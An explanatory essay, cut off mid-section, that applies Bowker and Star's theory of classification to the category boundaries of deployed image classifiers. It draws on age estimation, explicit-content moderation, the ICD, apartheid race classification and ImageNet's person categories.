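# Bowker and Star's account of classification and the category boundaries of image classifiers

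## How an image classifier draws a line between categories

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one or more categories from a list, usually with a score for each. IBM's *What is image classification?* describes one that researchers built to detect thirteen plant diseases from photographs of leaves, and others that physicians can use to find pneumonia in X-rays. A classifier counts as deployed once someone uses its output to treat people or things differently, for instance to hide a photograph or refuse a sale.

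Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that every classification system carries moral and political choices, which become hard to see once the system is in daily use. Applied to machine vision, their argument becomes the testable claim that the boundaries between a deployed image classifier's categories are normative commitments that nobody has audited. The claim has three parts.

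1. The boundaries embed value judgements. Where one category ends and the next begins depends at least partly on what somebody holds to be good or bad.
2. These judgements are normative commitments, meaning positions on how a system ought to treat cases, which one could ask some person or institution to justify.
3. Nobody has audited them. An audit is an examination against a stated criterion, by someone other than the people who made the choice, with a recorded result.

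A boundary can embed a value without being a commitment if it reflects the habits of the people who labelled the pictures but nobody ever took a position on it. If a company publishes its position on the boundary and lets outsiders examine it, the boundary is an audited commitment.

Two deployed systems serve as test cases. An age check estimates from a photograph of someone's face whether they are old enough to buy or see something, and the estimate can be verified against their date of birth. A filter for sexually explicit pictures picks out what a platform should hide or put behind a warning, and what counts as explicit is a matter of judgement.

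### Building a classifier

Building an image classifier starts with a label set, the list of categories it can return, and any written definitions of them. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the documentation for a commercial classifier that online platforms buy, groups the categories into "heads". Each head classifies the picture on one question, independently of the others. The broadest head for sexual content has three categories: explicit, suggestive, and neither. Under Hive's class descriptions, a visible female nipple makes a picture explicit, while a shirtless man makes it only suggestive.

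Training labels give the correct category for each picture in a training collection. Some labels come from existing records. Age estimators train on photographs of people whose ages are known, as Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No such record exists for "sexually explicit", so a person has to look at the picture and decide.

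Training then adjusts a mathematical function until its scores match the labels. Böhlen (2021), in *Classification, Slippage, Failure and Discovery*, describes the loop for the usual kind of neural network. The network receives a picture and produces a score for every category. An error function measures how far those scores lie from the desired ones. For each of the network's many internal numbers, its weights, the training program computes how the error would change if that weight grew slightly, and then moves the weight the opposite way:

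$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here *E* is the error and η is a small step size. The loop runs until the average error stops falling. Developers keep some labelled pictures out of training and use them to check the result. In this kind of training, the written definition reaches the model only through the labels, and only as well as the people labelling understood and applied it.

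Last, an operator sets a threshold and acts on the result. The social network Bluesky sends posted images to Hive and passes the returned scores to its own rule program. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* that a score of at least 0.90 for sexual activity triggers the label "porn", and a score of at least 0.96 for self-harm triggers a self-harm label. Each label has a default action, which is to hide the post, cover it with a warning, or only show the label. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, counted 7.3 million posts labelled "porn" in 2025. The median delay before the label appeared was 7.1 seconds, which leaves little time for a person to check the post first.

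An age check uses its estimate in a similar way. Under a "Challenge 25" policy, a seller asks for other proof of age from anyone whose estimated age is 25 or under, even where the legal limit is 18.

### Scores, ties and the decision boundary

Just before its answer, a typical network holds one raw score per category. These raw scores can be any numbers, so a function called softmax converts them into positive scores that add up to 1. For raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_c$, the score for category *i* is

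$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{c} e^{z_j}}$$

and the predicted category is the one with the largest score, as *IPGuard* (2019) sets out. Suppose a picture gets raw scores of 2.0 for explicit, 1.0 for suggestive and 0.1 for neither. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the answer is "explicit".

Softmax scores depend on which categories are on the list. If the developer removed "suggestive" from the example and the other two raw scores stayed as they were, the score for explicit would rise from 0.66 to 0.87, even though the picture was the same. The scores also have to add up to 1, and the classifier still picks a category, when none of them fits. Such pictures occur even in ImageNet, the research collection on which most classifiers have been compared. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in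 *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 of its pictures and found that 4.3% showed nothing on the list of 1,000 categories.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\{\, x : \exists\, i \neq j,\; p_i(x) = p_j(x) = \max_k p_k(x) \,\}$$

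A tie puts a picture on the active boundary only if the tied scores are the highest. A picture scored 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 is not on that boundary, because the tie is between two losing categories and does not affect the answer. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) makes this point explicitly. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the boundary without mentioning scores. Under its definition, an input lies on the boundary between two categories if an arbitrarily small change can switch the answer from one to the other.

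An image classifier takes a whole picture as its input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so the boundary between categories is a surface in a space with that many dimensions, and nobody can read it as they would read a rule. Lei and colleagues also found that the boundary changed when they retrained the same networks on the same data with different random seeds.

The operator's threshold usually differs from the model's own boundary. The model labels the example picture "explicit", but the picture's score of 0.66 would not pass a threshold of 0.90. In a softmax head with only two categories, the scores tie when the raw scores are equal, and a score of 0.90 requires the leading raw score to be ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2. If the raw score for "explicit" leads by less than that, the model labels the picture "explicit" but the platform treats it as if it were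 in the other category.

### Four things called a category boundary

So the phrase "category boundary", the place where one category ends and another begins, can refer to at least four different things.

| Meaning | Face-based age check | Filter for explicit pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition | A legal age, counted from the date of birth | A text on what counts as explicit |
| Training labels | Ages taken from records | People's decisions about particular pictures |
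| Decision boundary | Faces whose estimated age equals the cut-off | Pictures for which "explicit" ties with another category for the top score |
| Threshold | The cut-off, such as 25 for a legal limit of 18 | The score that triggers action, such as 0.90 |

Whether a boundary embeds a value judgement can vary by row. In the age check, a person's date of birth involves no view about what is good or bad, and neither does a training label copied from a passport file, barring clerical errors. Choosing the cut-off does involve a value judgement, because a higher one stops more minors but also requires more adults to show identity documents. Hanaoka and colleagues decline to recommend a cut-off because applications and jurisdictions differ.

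The age check's decision boundary is harder to place. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators on the self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken every day since 2000. Kalina ages by only a day between pictures, but even the steadiest algorithms had errors with a standard deviation of about two years. The six algorithms in the original test almost always overestimated his age, and the evaluators did not know why. They listed clothing, hair, room lighting and sensor noise as sources of the short-term scatter, none of which should affect an estimate of age. A man near the cut-off could get a different result from one day to the next, and it would be odd to call that change anyone's position on how to treat him.

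The written definition for the explicit-picture filter already involves a value judgment, since it treats women's chests and men's chests differently. It is also less clear whose definition it is, because Bluesky's rule program assembles the "porn" label from several of Hive's categories, including sexual activity and realistic nudity. To describe the label in one sentence, Majumdar and colleagues had to combine Bluesky's moderation profile, a guide for developers and comments in the program code. The threshold, by contrast, may have been set with very little thought. Hive suggests starting with a score above 0.90 and advises customers to refine it on their own data. Majumdar and colleagues call Bluesky's fixed thresholds "potentially arbitrary".

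### Purpose-built classifiers and general models in 2026

The classifiers described so far are purpose-built, each trained for one list of categories, and they remain in wide use. Hive sells one. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free model that checks text and images for harmful content, and the customer decides what to do with the results. Developers also keep building age estimators. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* names four new entries in the May 2026 round of NIST's evaluation.

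General vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words, are also used to classify images. The operator writes the categories into the instructions. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) say the shift to these models is practical because a classifier with fixed categories needs retraining whenever the policy changes, while a general model can in principle just be given the new policy. To test this, they labelled one set of pictures under five policies. None of the pictures was "unsafe" under the most permissive policy, and 59% were under the strictest. Models that earlier developers had tuned to a single policy did badly on the others, so vision-language models do not automatically adapt to new policies. There are now also smaller models built for the purpose, such as the one in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*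 (2026), which applies a customer's own written policy to images.

Purpose-built models were more accurate than a general model on a long fixed list of categories in a comparison by Kisel and colleagues. The best of them, EVA-02, matched ImageNet's original labels on 90% of pictures, against 76% for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 that had all 1,000 category names in its instructions. With corrected labels, GPT-4o rose to 82% and EVA-02 stayed at 90%, so a good part of the gap came from errors in the labels. About 5% of GPT-4o's answers were not on the list, which softmax makes impossible for a purpose-built classifier. Somebody has to decide how to count such answers when testing a general model.

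Newer general models do well where the category needs interpretation. Majumdar and colleagues gave several of them Bluesky's moderation policy and compared their decisions on 1,000 random posts with those of human annotators. They scored each system by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged posts that were harmful with the share of harmful posts that were flagged. Gemini 3.5 reached 0.60 and Bluesky's deployed system 0.22. The annotators judged only 2.7% of the posts harmful, so the figures rest on about 27 posts, and they cover text as well as pictures. Still, the difference is large, with Gemini 3.5 catching two thirds of the harmful posts and the deployed system about one in eight.

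The four meanings of "category boundary" still apply after the change of method, but in different ways. The written definition becomes part of the working system, because the model reads it each time. There may be no training labels for the category, only the enormous general collection the model learned from. There may also be no score to set a threshold on, if the model only answers "porn" or "safe". There is still a decision boundary, since small changes to a picture can flip the answer, and the wording of the definition does not fully determine where that boundary lies. Majumdar and colleagues gave two general models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the same complete policy, and the two usually agreed. But among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Qwen 3.5 often answered "porn" where Gemma 4 answered "sexual", Bluesky's label for pictures that are suggestive but not explicit. Two of the researchers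 reviewed the disagreements and preferred Gemma 4's answer in 89% of these "porn"/"sexual" cases. Across all the disagreements, however, they often differed about which model had decided better. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance alone would give, was only 0.27, and Majumdar and colleagues take this as a sign of how subjective the judgements are.

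## What Bowker and Star say a classification system does

Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) draws its evidence mostly from death certificates, identity papers and hospital records, where people did the sorting by hand. But their theory is about classification in general, so if it is right, it should hold for image classifiers too.

Bowker and Star define a classification as a division of the world in space, time or both. A classification system is a set of boxes, literal or metaphorical, into which people put things to do bureaucratic or scientific work. An ideal system would have three properties.

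1. It sorts by consistent principles. A family tree sorts people by descent, for example, and a pile of letters may be in order of arrival.
2. Its categories are mutually exclusive, so each thing belongs in exactly one box.
3. It is complete, with a place for everything in the area it covers.

No working system Bowker and Star had looked at met these requirements, and they doubted that any could. A library may shelve its books by the Library of Congress system but also put best sellers on a rental shelf and lock pornographic books away. Exclusivity fails when people disagree about which category something belongs in, as doctors do with controversial diseases. Completeness fails when someone has a reason to leave something out. For example, someone who discovers a new species on a valuable building site may be pressured to keep quiet.

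A related paper, *How things (actor-net)work*, drops the three properties as requirements. In the book, anything that people consistently call and treat as a classification system counts as one, so a label set easily qualifies. A softmax classifier appears to be exclusive and complete because it gives every picture one top category (barring ties), but it does this even when no category fits, so a forced answer doesn't show that the system is complete.

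### The International Classification of Diseases

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's list of diseases and causes of death. Committees have revised it roughly every ten years since the 1890s. Bowker and Star read the records of those revisions in Geneva and found a tangle of competing schemes rather than growing agreement. The list follows at least four principles at once. Some of its features had no medical reason. For example, the original version had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the census sheets then in use.

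To count stillbirths and infant deaths separately, somebody has to decide when a life has begun. In the 1920s Maryland, historically a Catholic state, counted every product of conception, while Washington State counted only those past the seventh month of pregnancy. A statistical committee tried using breathing as the test, but then had to decide whether trying to breathe was enough. Under a 1930 compromise, a baby's death counted as an infant death if the baby had tried to breathe three times, and as a stillbirth otherwise. People who lost such arguments could present their case as purely technical. The book's chapter *The ICD as Information Infrastructure* quotes a 1927 objector who called a proposed new definition of stillbirth "unscientific".

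Priests, feminists and medical ethicists debated for decades when a human life begins. A coding rule about three breaths, far more obscure than their debate, answered a version of the same question and let a clerk fill in the form. Bowker and Star conclude that such rules do not resolve moral disputes and may hide them.

UNSW Embryology's reference page *Birth* gives the World Health Organization's 2015 threshold for stillbirth as 28 weeks of pregnancy or 1,000 grams, and Australia's as 20 weeks or 400 grams. A fetus that dies at 24 weeks weighing 600 grams is therefore a stillbirth in Australian figures but not in the international ones. *Definitions terminology and standards* (Blencowe, 2024) reports that the guidance on recording these deaths changed again in 2022.

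### Residual categories

A residual category, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", holds cases that fit nowhere else. The makers of the ICD spread these categories through the whole list, so "not elsewhere classified" appears in many places but never as a top-level category. They did this to keep the statistics credible. The statistician Jacques Bertillon estimated that putting all the residual categories in one place would class more than half the deaths in Paris in 1900 as "other". Scattering the uncertain cases kept any single disease or region from absorbing too many of them.

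Residual categories are useful because they let a doctor record uncertainty instead of inventing a diagnosis, but they also let a hurried doctor avoid making one. In a Berlin table from the turn of the twentieth century, doctors reported 1,571 cases of acute bronchitis, 225 of chronic bronchitis, and 12,844 of bronchitis with no further description.

In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) examines what happens to people who end up in a residual category. "None of the above" on a survey can cover things that are shameful, undiscovered or just unlisted, and the form does not distinguish them. The standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 "not elsewhere classified" categories, and a job goes into one of them if too few people hold it. Star points out that Prime Minister would be a residual occupation by that rule, because a rule based on numbers misses whatever is rare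 and important.

Early AIDS cases show how a classification can fail people who don't fit its categories. Doctors had known Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that first appears on the skin, as a rare disease of elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent. In the late 1970s it began to appear in younger men in San Francisco, and an early name for the new condition was "gay-related immune deficiency". Patients who were not gay men, such as people who had received blood transfusions, fit neither the old category nor the new one, and their cases went unexplained for several years.

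Star also describes a kind of misfit that no "other" box records. She had heard that credit-card firms treated buying a skull-shaped gear knob as a sign of poor creditworthiness. A careful driver who buys one is classed as a bad risk, and nothing in the firm's data shows the mistake. The example is hearsay, but the mechanism is plausible. It matters for image classifiers because an image that fits its category badly but gets a confident score looks like any other result.

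### Race classification under apartheid

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required the state to assign everyone to a racial group. The government called the four main groups European (or White), Asiatic, Coloured (meaning of mixed race) and Native (or Bantu). This assignment, together with the Group Areas Act passed the same year, determined where people could live and work. Other laws used it to regulate schooling, voting, marriage and the use of buses.

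The government wanted what Bowker and Star call Aristotelian categories, in which a thing belongs if it meets necessary and sufficient conditions. For example, a whole number is even if and only if it is divisible by two, and no even number is more even than another. People also use prototype categories, in which they judge a thing by its likeness to typical examples. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, so someone judging by likeness might hesitate to call a penguin a bird. Race had no scientific definition that could provide necessary and sufficient conditions, so officials judged people by their likeness to typical examples, even though the law still required certainty.

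At first the classification boards ignored descent and judged people by "appearance and general acceptance and repute". Bowker and Star suspect this was because nearly all White South Africans had some traceable Black ancestry, though a member of parliament, De Klerk, said in 1962 that the old records were too poor to use. Officials looked at people's skin, hair and bone structure, and had some turn sideways to study their profiles. Some officials tested hair by sticking a pencil in it and asking the person to bend down. If the pencil stayed in, the person could not be Coloured and remained Black. One observer estimated a case took about twelve minutes.

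Mixing the two kinds of category let officials hold people to the rule or to the impression, whichever suited. When neighbours swore that David Wong, a man born in China to Chinese parents, was generally accepted as White, he got a White identity card. Parliament then changed the law so that a person who admitted to a particular descent would be classified by it. In 1983 the method failed completely for a newborn left on the steps of a Johannesburg hospital, because she had no known parents and no reputation. A newspaper reported that a flat nose and wavy hair could decide her fate.

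The book's introduction puts the number of people who formally appealed against their classification at over 100,000, and its chapter on apartheid puts it at about 100,000. Most of the appeals failed. In 1968, the state reclassified 91 people from Coloured to White and 136 from Bantu to Coloured, all at their own request. It moved another 38 in the opposite direction, from White to Coloured or from Coloured to Bantu. Four of them had asked to move, and the state reclassified the other 34 on its own initiative.

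Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, was the son of a Coloured man and a White woman. Officials first registered him as White. Under apartheid they reclassified him as Coloured, then changed his group twice more as he moved between neighbourhoods and married women of different races. He had to go abroad for these marriages. Finally they classified both him and his wife Farina, who had been classified as Asian, as Coloured so that the family could live together. He was fifty when a new birth certificate changed his official race for the fifth time.

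Bowker and Star use the word torque for the strain on a person whose life does not fit the categories that others apply to it. They first developed the idea from tuberculosis patients, whose life plans conflicted with the course of the disease and the sanatorium's timetable. Under apartheid, an appeal against a racial classification took 14 months on average. A child appealing to be reclassified as White could not attend a White school in the meantime, and attending a Coloured school could later count as evidence against her, so some children studied by post.

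Sandra Laing grew up with White parents. When she was ten, her boarding school expelled her for being Coloured, and she could legally keep living at home only if she registered as a servant. Her parents appealed, and after two years the state reclassified her as White, but other White parents still judged her Coloured by sight and did not want her in class with their children. As an adult she lived with a Black man and applied to be reclassified again so that they could live together legally.

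Apartheid's purpose was racial domination, so its values are obvious. The example is useful because it shows in detail how such a system handles borderline cases, where applying a formal rule depends on someone's quick visual judgment.

### The classification of nursing work

In the third case, people asked to be classified. A team at the University of Iowa, led by Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek, built the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) to describe what nurses do. The first version had 336 interventions, each with a name, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. Nurses tried out the categories at work and suggested new ones, and the team added more than 50 from 1992 onwards.

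The nurses wanted their work to be visible, because hospitals usually included it in the price of the room. One nurse told Bowker and Star, "I am not a bed!" With a list of interventions, researchers could compare nursing across hospitals and measure its results, and nurses could argue for a budget.

But an administrator can also use the list to watch nurses. Once every task has a name and a price, a hospital can count how often each nurse does it, prescribe how to do it, and give the simpler tasks to cheaper staff. The designers knew this, and Bowker and Star describe it as a danger rather than something that had already happened. Some nursing work is also hard to list. NIC includes humour as an intervention, for example, but it is hard to say whether a sarcastic remark counts or when the intervention ends.

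The level of detail was political because specifying too little made nurses' work invisible again, and specifying too much took away their discretion. An earlier study by Star and a colleague, which the book recounts, found a similar conflict at a health insurer. Doctors wanted very fine categories so they could bill for each procedure separately, while data entry staff wanted a few broad ones.

### "Not bad, but dangerous"

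Bowker and Star argue from cases like these that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". A form records some distinctions and omits others, and people who depend on an omitted distinction are worse off. Every scheme has to leave some out, because one that recorded everything would be unusable. Bowker and Star call choosing what to leave out an ethical choice, and as such "not bad, but dangerous".

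Bowker and Star mean this to hold for all category systems, but their evidence for that is thinner: several detailed cases and some brief examples, such as the classification of farm seeds, which they concede is "not obviously fraught with moral weight". They did choose the ICD with this problem in mind, since its politics were quieter than those of psychiatric diagnosis, where activists had openly fought over whether homosexuality was an illness. The ICD shows that a dull technical list can contain moral choices, but not that every line on every list is a moral choice. The census sheets look like a counterexample. Paper size fixed the number of diseases, and although this limit presumably affected which diseases got a name, nobody appears to have chosen it for a moral reason. Whether such an effect counts as a commitment is a separate question.

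Bowker and Star also argue that people stop noticing the choice. They use "infrastructure" for systems that other work depends on, such as plumbing, electrical standards or the codes on a death certificate. The better such a system works, the less people notice it. Any written record of the arguments that produced it goes into an archive, while the result goes into forms and software. New staff learn the categories along with the job and come to take them for granted, which the book calls naturalization.

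The world may also change to match the categories, which Bowker and Star call convergence. Once a censor rates a film X, its director has a strong incentive to make it really X-rated. If doctors record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments, every disease will look physical. Afterwards the category seems to have been right all along, and checking it against the world will not easily reveal that someone could have chosen a different one.

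Bowker and Star's claim that the choice is hidden applies to people for whom the system works, who usually include those running it. The same infrastructure can be a barrier to people who do not fit it, and they notice it constantly. Sandra Laing's family, for example, could hardly overlook race classification.

### The limits they set

Bowker and Star say there is "no simple prediction" from a set of political alliances to a particular classification used in a particular way. This is partly because several parties usually try to shape a scheme, so it reflects the tension between them rather than any one party's position. A classification is also a tool for finding out about the world, and some ways of dividing up the world don't fit it. Knowing that a company sells advertising, or that a government is conservative, is therefore not enough to predict where its categories will fall.

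The written scheme also doesn't determine how people use it. Bowker and Star compare this to early nineteenth-century England, where the list of capital crimes grew while executions fell, because juries would not impose the penalty. They also imagine two clerks entering data into the same system. One regards abortion as a crime and leaves it out of the medical records, while the other regards it as a routine procedure and includes it. Someone who later compiles statistics from the records may never learn of the difference. To find the values in a classification, a critic therefore has to study both the text and how people use it, and cannot infer them from who the designers were.

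Bowker and Star also accept that some choices will sometimes be out of view, writing that "Black boxes are necessary, and not necessarily evil". A manual from 1927 listed some 8,300 terms for causes of death, which could combine in 34 million ways on a certificate. Complete instructions would have filled 61 volumes of a thousand pages each, for a task that most doctors found boring. The nurses' case shows another risk, which is that making work visible also exposes the worker.

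Bowker and Star ask only that classifications be flexible, that users know about the politics in them, and that the classifications "explicitly retain traces of their construction", so that somebody who wants to reopen a decision can find out that there was one. The loss of these traces is therefore a strong tendency but not inevitable. A company that recorded why it drew each category boundary, and who had objected, would be doing what the book recommends.

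### From paper forms to machine learning

Twenty years later, Bowker applied the theory to machine learning. In *Unsupervised by any other name*, Bechmann and Bowker (2019) argue that learning from data does not do away with human classification. They describe five steps at which people still classify. People often repeat these steps and don't always follow the same order.

| Step | What people decide | An effect on what the system can see |
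|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | What to predict, and how many outcomes to allow | A short list tends to hold stereotyped outcomes |
| Choosing data | Whom and what to sample, and what to discard as meaningless | People who do not use social media drop out |
| Selecting a model | Whether to train a new one or adapt an existing one, and which thresholds to set | An existing model brings biases that nobody has documented |
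| Preparing data | How to put everything into a standard form | Shrinking an image may remove details that mark a minority category |
| Training and deployment | How to read the scores and errors, and whether to retrain | Studying the errors can reveal sub-categories missing from the list |

They illustrate the steps with two experiments on Facebook data. The first used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, without a list of categories to learn from. People still had to choose the number of groups, clean the text according to their idea of a meaningful group, and examine and name the resulting groups.

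In their second experiment, Bechmann and Bowker trained an image network to guess whether a picture's uploader was male or female. The pictures were ordinary uploads rather than portraits, so the network often had to rely on something other than a face. Although the label was a fact about the uploader and not a judgement of the picture, the network could only learn what men and women in the sample tended to post. It will label a man as female if he posts the kind of picture that mostly women post, and it has no category for anyone who is neither. Bechmann and Bowker say that a developer's choices here may discriminate along stereotyped lines, because the data already contain the stereotypes and nobody has added alternative categories.

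They offer both experiments as illustrations, not as findings, so the experiments show where people make choices but not how much harm follows. Their remedy resembles the book's. They want developers to document the choices made at each step, and they think critics have relied too much on getting access to the model. They also warn against removing sensitive categories such as race or gender from the data, because developers who do so can no longer test whether the system discriminates on those grounds.

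### Five predictions for image classifiers

Bowker and Star's account yields five predictions about deployed image classifiers, though they do not state them in this form. Each prediction could turn out to be false.

1. **Changing the scheme changes who bears the errors.** If a developer redraws the categories and runs the same pictures through again, the mistakes should fall on different people. The prediction fails if a new scheme only makes the classifier better or worse for everyone alike.

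2. **Rules and prototypes are mixed.** The written definition will set conditions, but the people who label and the model they train will partly go by likeness to typical examples. Pictures that meet the definition but look unusual should therefore go wrong more often than typical ones.

3. **Misfits go into a residual category or into a category that does not fit them.** For a softmax classifier this is nearly true by design, so the informative question is which pictures end up there, and whether anybody keeps count.

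4. **The choices lose their traces.** Someone who asks why a line lies where it does should usually find no record of who decided it, or what the alternatives were. An operator who can produce such a record is a counterexample, and of a kind that the book encourages.

5. **The strain falls on people who do not fit.** Mistakes should pile up on the same people, who then have to appeal, produce documents or change what they do, while everyone else hardly notices the system. An error rate for pictures cannot test this. It takes evidence about particular people over time, and about what each mistake cost them.

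## Choosing the list of categories

The label set is the part of an image classifier most like the forms and registers that Bowker and Star studied, because people write it down before training starts and anyone with a copy can read it. If Bowker and Star's predictions are wrong about the label set, they are unlikely to be right about the parts that exist only as numbers.

### ImageNet's "person" categories

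Researchers at Princeton and Stanford created ImageNet, the research collection that most developers use to compare classifiers, in 2009. They took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary database from the 1980s that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how the builders collected pictures for each noun from image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to click on the pictures that showed the thing named. The collection grew to 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 were kinds of person.

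The builders had removed nouns whose WordNet definitions marked them as slurs or offensive, but many others remained. The word "debtor" was in WordNet and the search engine returned some pictures for it, but nobody seems to have decided that a computer should recognise a debtor from a photograph. Yang and colleagues add that workers tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing.

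ImageNet's person categories became widely known in September 2019 through *Excavating AI*, an essay by the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen. The essay describes a child in sunglasses labelled a "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat labelled a "snob". Crawford and Paglen also trained a program, ImageNet Roulette, on the person categories alone, so that people could upload photographs of themselves and see the labels it produced.

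Crawford and Paglen divide a training collection into the overall scheme, the individual categories and the labelled pictures, and argue that all three are political. In ImageNet's scheme, for instance, an adult body is either male or female. Some of its categories describe people and others judge them, but the list treats both kinds alike. Labelling a picture assumes that each noun has an essence that a photograph can show. ImageNet had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a promotion doesn't change how someone looks. Crawford and Paglen conclude that deleting the offensive words would not fix this, because choosing and labelling pictures is "itself a form of politics". They cite *Sorting Things Out* for the claim that all classification is political, so their essay applies Bowker and Star's account and is not independent evidence for it.

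### The cleanup and what followed

ImageNet's maintainers were already reviewing the list when the essay appeared. They had taken the pictures of people offline that January, and according to The Art Newspaper (2019) they said their review had been going on for a year. Yang and colleagues, who included two of ImageNet's creators, asked twelve graduate students to flag any category that was offensive in itself or that might offend if someone misapplied it, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. Paid online workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each remaining category called up a mental image. The researchers advised against training on any category with an average rating below 4.

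| | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of person | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Judged unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Kept as safe, but not picturable | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left after both steps | 158 | 133,697 |

Of the unsafe categories, 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 only in some, according to The Art Newspaper. Yang and colleagues called the others safe only "temporarily", because words change their meaning. They chose the cut-off of 4 after looking through the results, and said other researchers could change it. "Bookworm" fell below it at 3.77, and "rock star" passed at 4.86. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0, although being female is the only part of being a daughter that a photograph can show. The researchers suspected that raters with a daughter had pictured their own.

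Even the categories that passed show the mixture of rules and prototypes that Bowker and Star's account predicts. WordNet's definition of a mother doesn't require her to be holding a child, but most pictures under "mother" show a woman holding one, because search engines return the most distinctive pictures first. Similarly, most pictures under "beekeeper" show people with bees. This is evidence only about the collection, because Yang and colleagues did not test whether a classifier does worse on a beekeeper who is away from the hives.

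They trained a network on 143 of the safe categories to see whether picturable ones were easier to learn. It got 64% of pictures right in the picturable categories and 53% in the rest, and the correlation between how picturable a category was rated and the network's accuracy on it was weak, at 0.23. One of the unpicturable categories was "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. The network got 89% of its pictures right, because many of them showed ancient artefacts rather than people. High accuracy therefore does not show that a category makes sense, since it may only mean that the pictures in it look alike.

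*The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) traced what happened next. In 2021 the maintainers released a version that kept only 158 of the person categories, and it is the only full version on ImageNet's website. But 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories remained in it because they also had another label. Some that used to be under "cover girl" are now under "G-string". The 158 categories still include "friend" and "stranger", which nobody can identify from a photograph without knowing who is looking at it. All the pictures under "rapper" show Black men.

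Few developers switched to the new version. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models trained on the full ImageNet in a popular public library of vision models, 20 of them trained after the release. Only one used the 2021 version. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which the official site no longer offers, and 32 used Google's variant of it. The 24 included seven versions of EVA-02, the model family that did best in the accuracy comparison by Kisel and colleagues. New lists also still draw on WordNet. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for testing whether vision models treat people fairly, takes its person categories from WordNet's person branch.

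### How far the person categories reached

Most researchers use "ImageNet" to mean a smaller version with 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of person (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). A classifier trained on that version cannot label anyone a loser. Models trained on the full collection are usually trained again on a different list of categories, and then return only categories from that second list. The first round of training may still affect how such a model handles pictures of people, but Luccioni and Crawford did not measure this. They also acknowledge that they cannot know how many commercial systems have used ImageNet. The case is therefore good evidence of how a label set comes to contain value judgements, but weak evidence that these particular judgements harmed people through a deployed classifier.

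Lyons (2020), in *Excavating “Excavating AI”*, objects that Crawford and Paglen treat very different collections as if they were all "training sets". Their main example is JAFFE, which contains photographs of ten Japanese women making seven facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen read it as an attempt to teach machines that a face reveals a person's true emotion. Lyons, who helped make JAFFE, replies that he and his colleagues wanted to study how people perceive expressions. In their original article they trained no algorithm on the pictures. They described the expressions as posed, and included a file with a warning about the labels. JAFFE first served as a training set later, when Lyons and the computer vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang worked on classifying expressions automatically. Many other researchers have since used it to compare classifiers.

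Lyons has a stake in the argument, but the objection is sound as far as the makers' intentions go. It is also an example of the lost traces that Bowker and Star predict. JAFFE's makers wrote down their reservations, but Lyons doubts that most of the engineers who use the dataset have thought much about the psychology of emotion. The people who wrote the list used "anger" to name a pose, and someone who trains a classifier on it may take the word to mean a feeling. A reader therefore cannot tell from the words on a list alone which judgement it contains.

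Lyons also complains that Crawford and Paglen exhibited and published photographs of private people without their consent, while criticising others for doing the same. The editor of the journal that reprinted the essay *Excavating AI* (2021) later removed one figure and replaced part of another because of concerns about copyright and consent.

### Would a better list be enough?

How to choose a new list of categories depends on what is wrong with the old one. In *Ethics and AI Classification*, Brown (2025) finds five different arguments in Crawford's 2021 book *Atlas of AI*, and they lead to conflicting conclusions about whether anyone could correct a list.

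| What is wrong, on each argument | What could be done about it |
|---|---|
| The list contains bad categories | Revise it carefully, and again as language changes |
| The list reflects prejudice built into language and society | Change those first |
| The list sorts people as if they were things | Leave people off it, or find ways of describing them that respect them as persons |
| Dividing things into categories always exercises power | Nothing removes this, but it matters who decides |
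| Turning things into data strips them of their context | Nothing, as long as the classifying goes on |

Brown thinks Crawford leans towards the argument about power but never quite settles on it.

ImageNet's history partly supports several of these. Revision worked for the slurs, since a classifier trained on the 2021 version cannot return them. It could not fix "stranger", because a picture does not show what makes someone a stranger. More careful graduate students could not have changed that, so the only remedy is to drop the category.

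The argument about power may be correct, but it does little to help someone choose between two lists. If every list exercises power, that is no reason to prefer a list under which children are never labeled thieves to one under which they often are. Comparing the lists requires classifying the same pictures with both.

### What a closed list does with misfits

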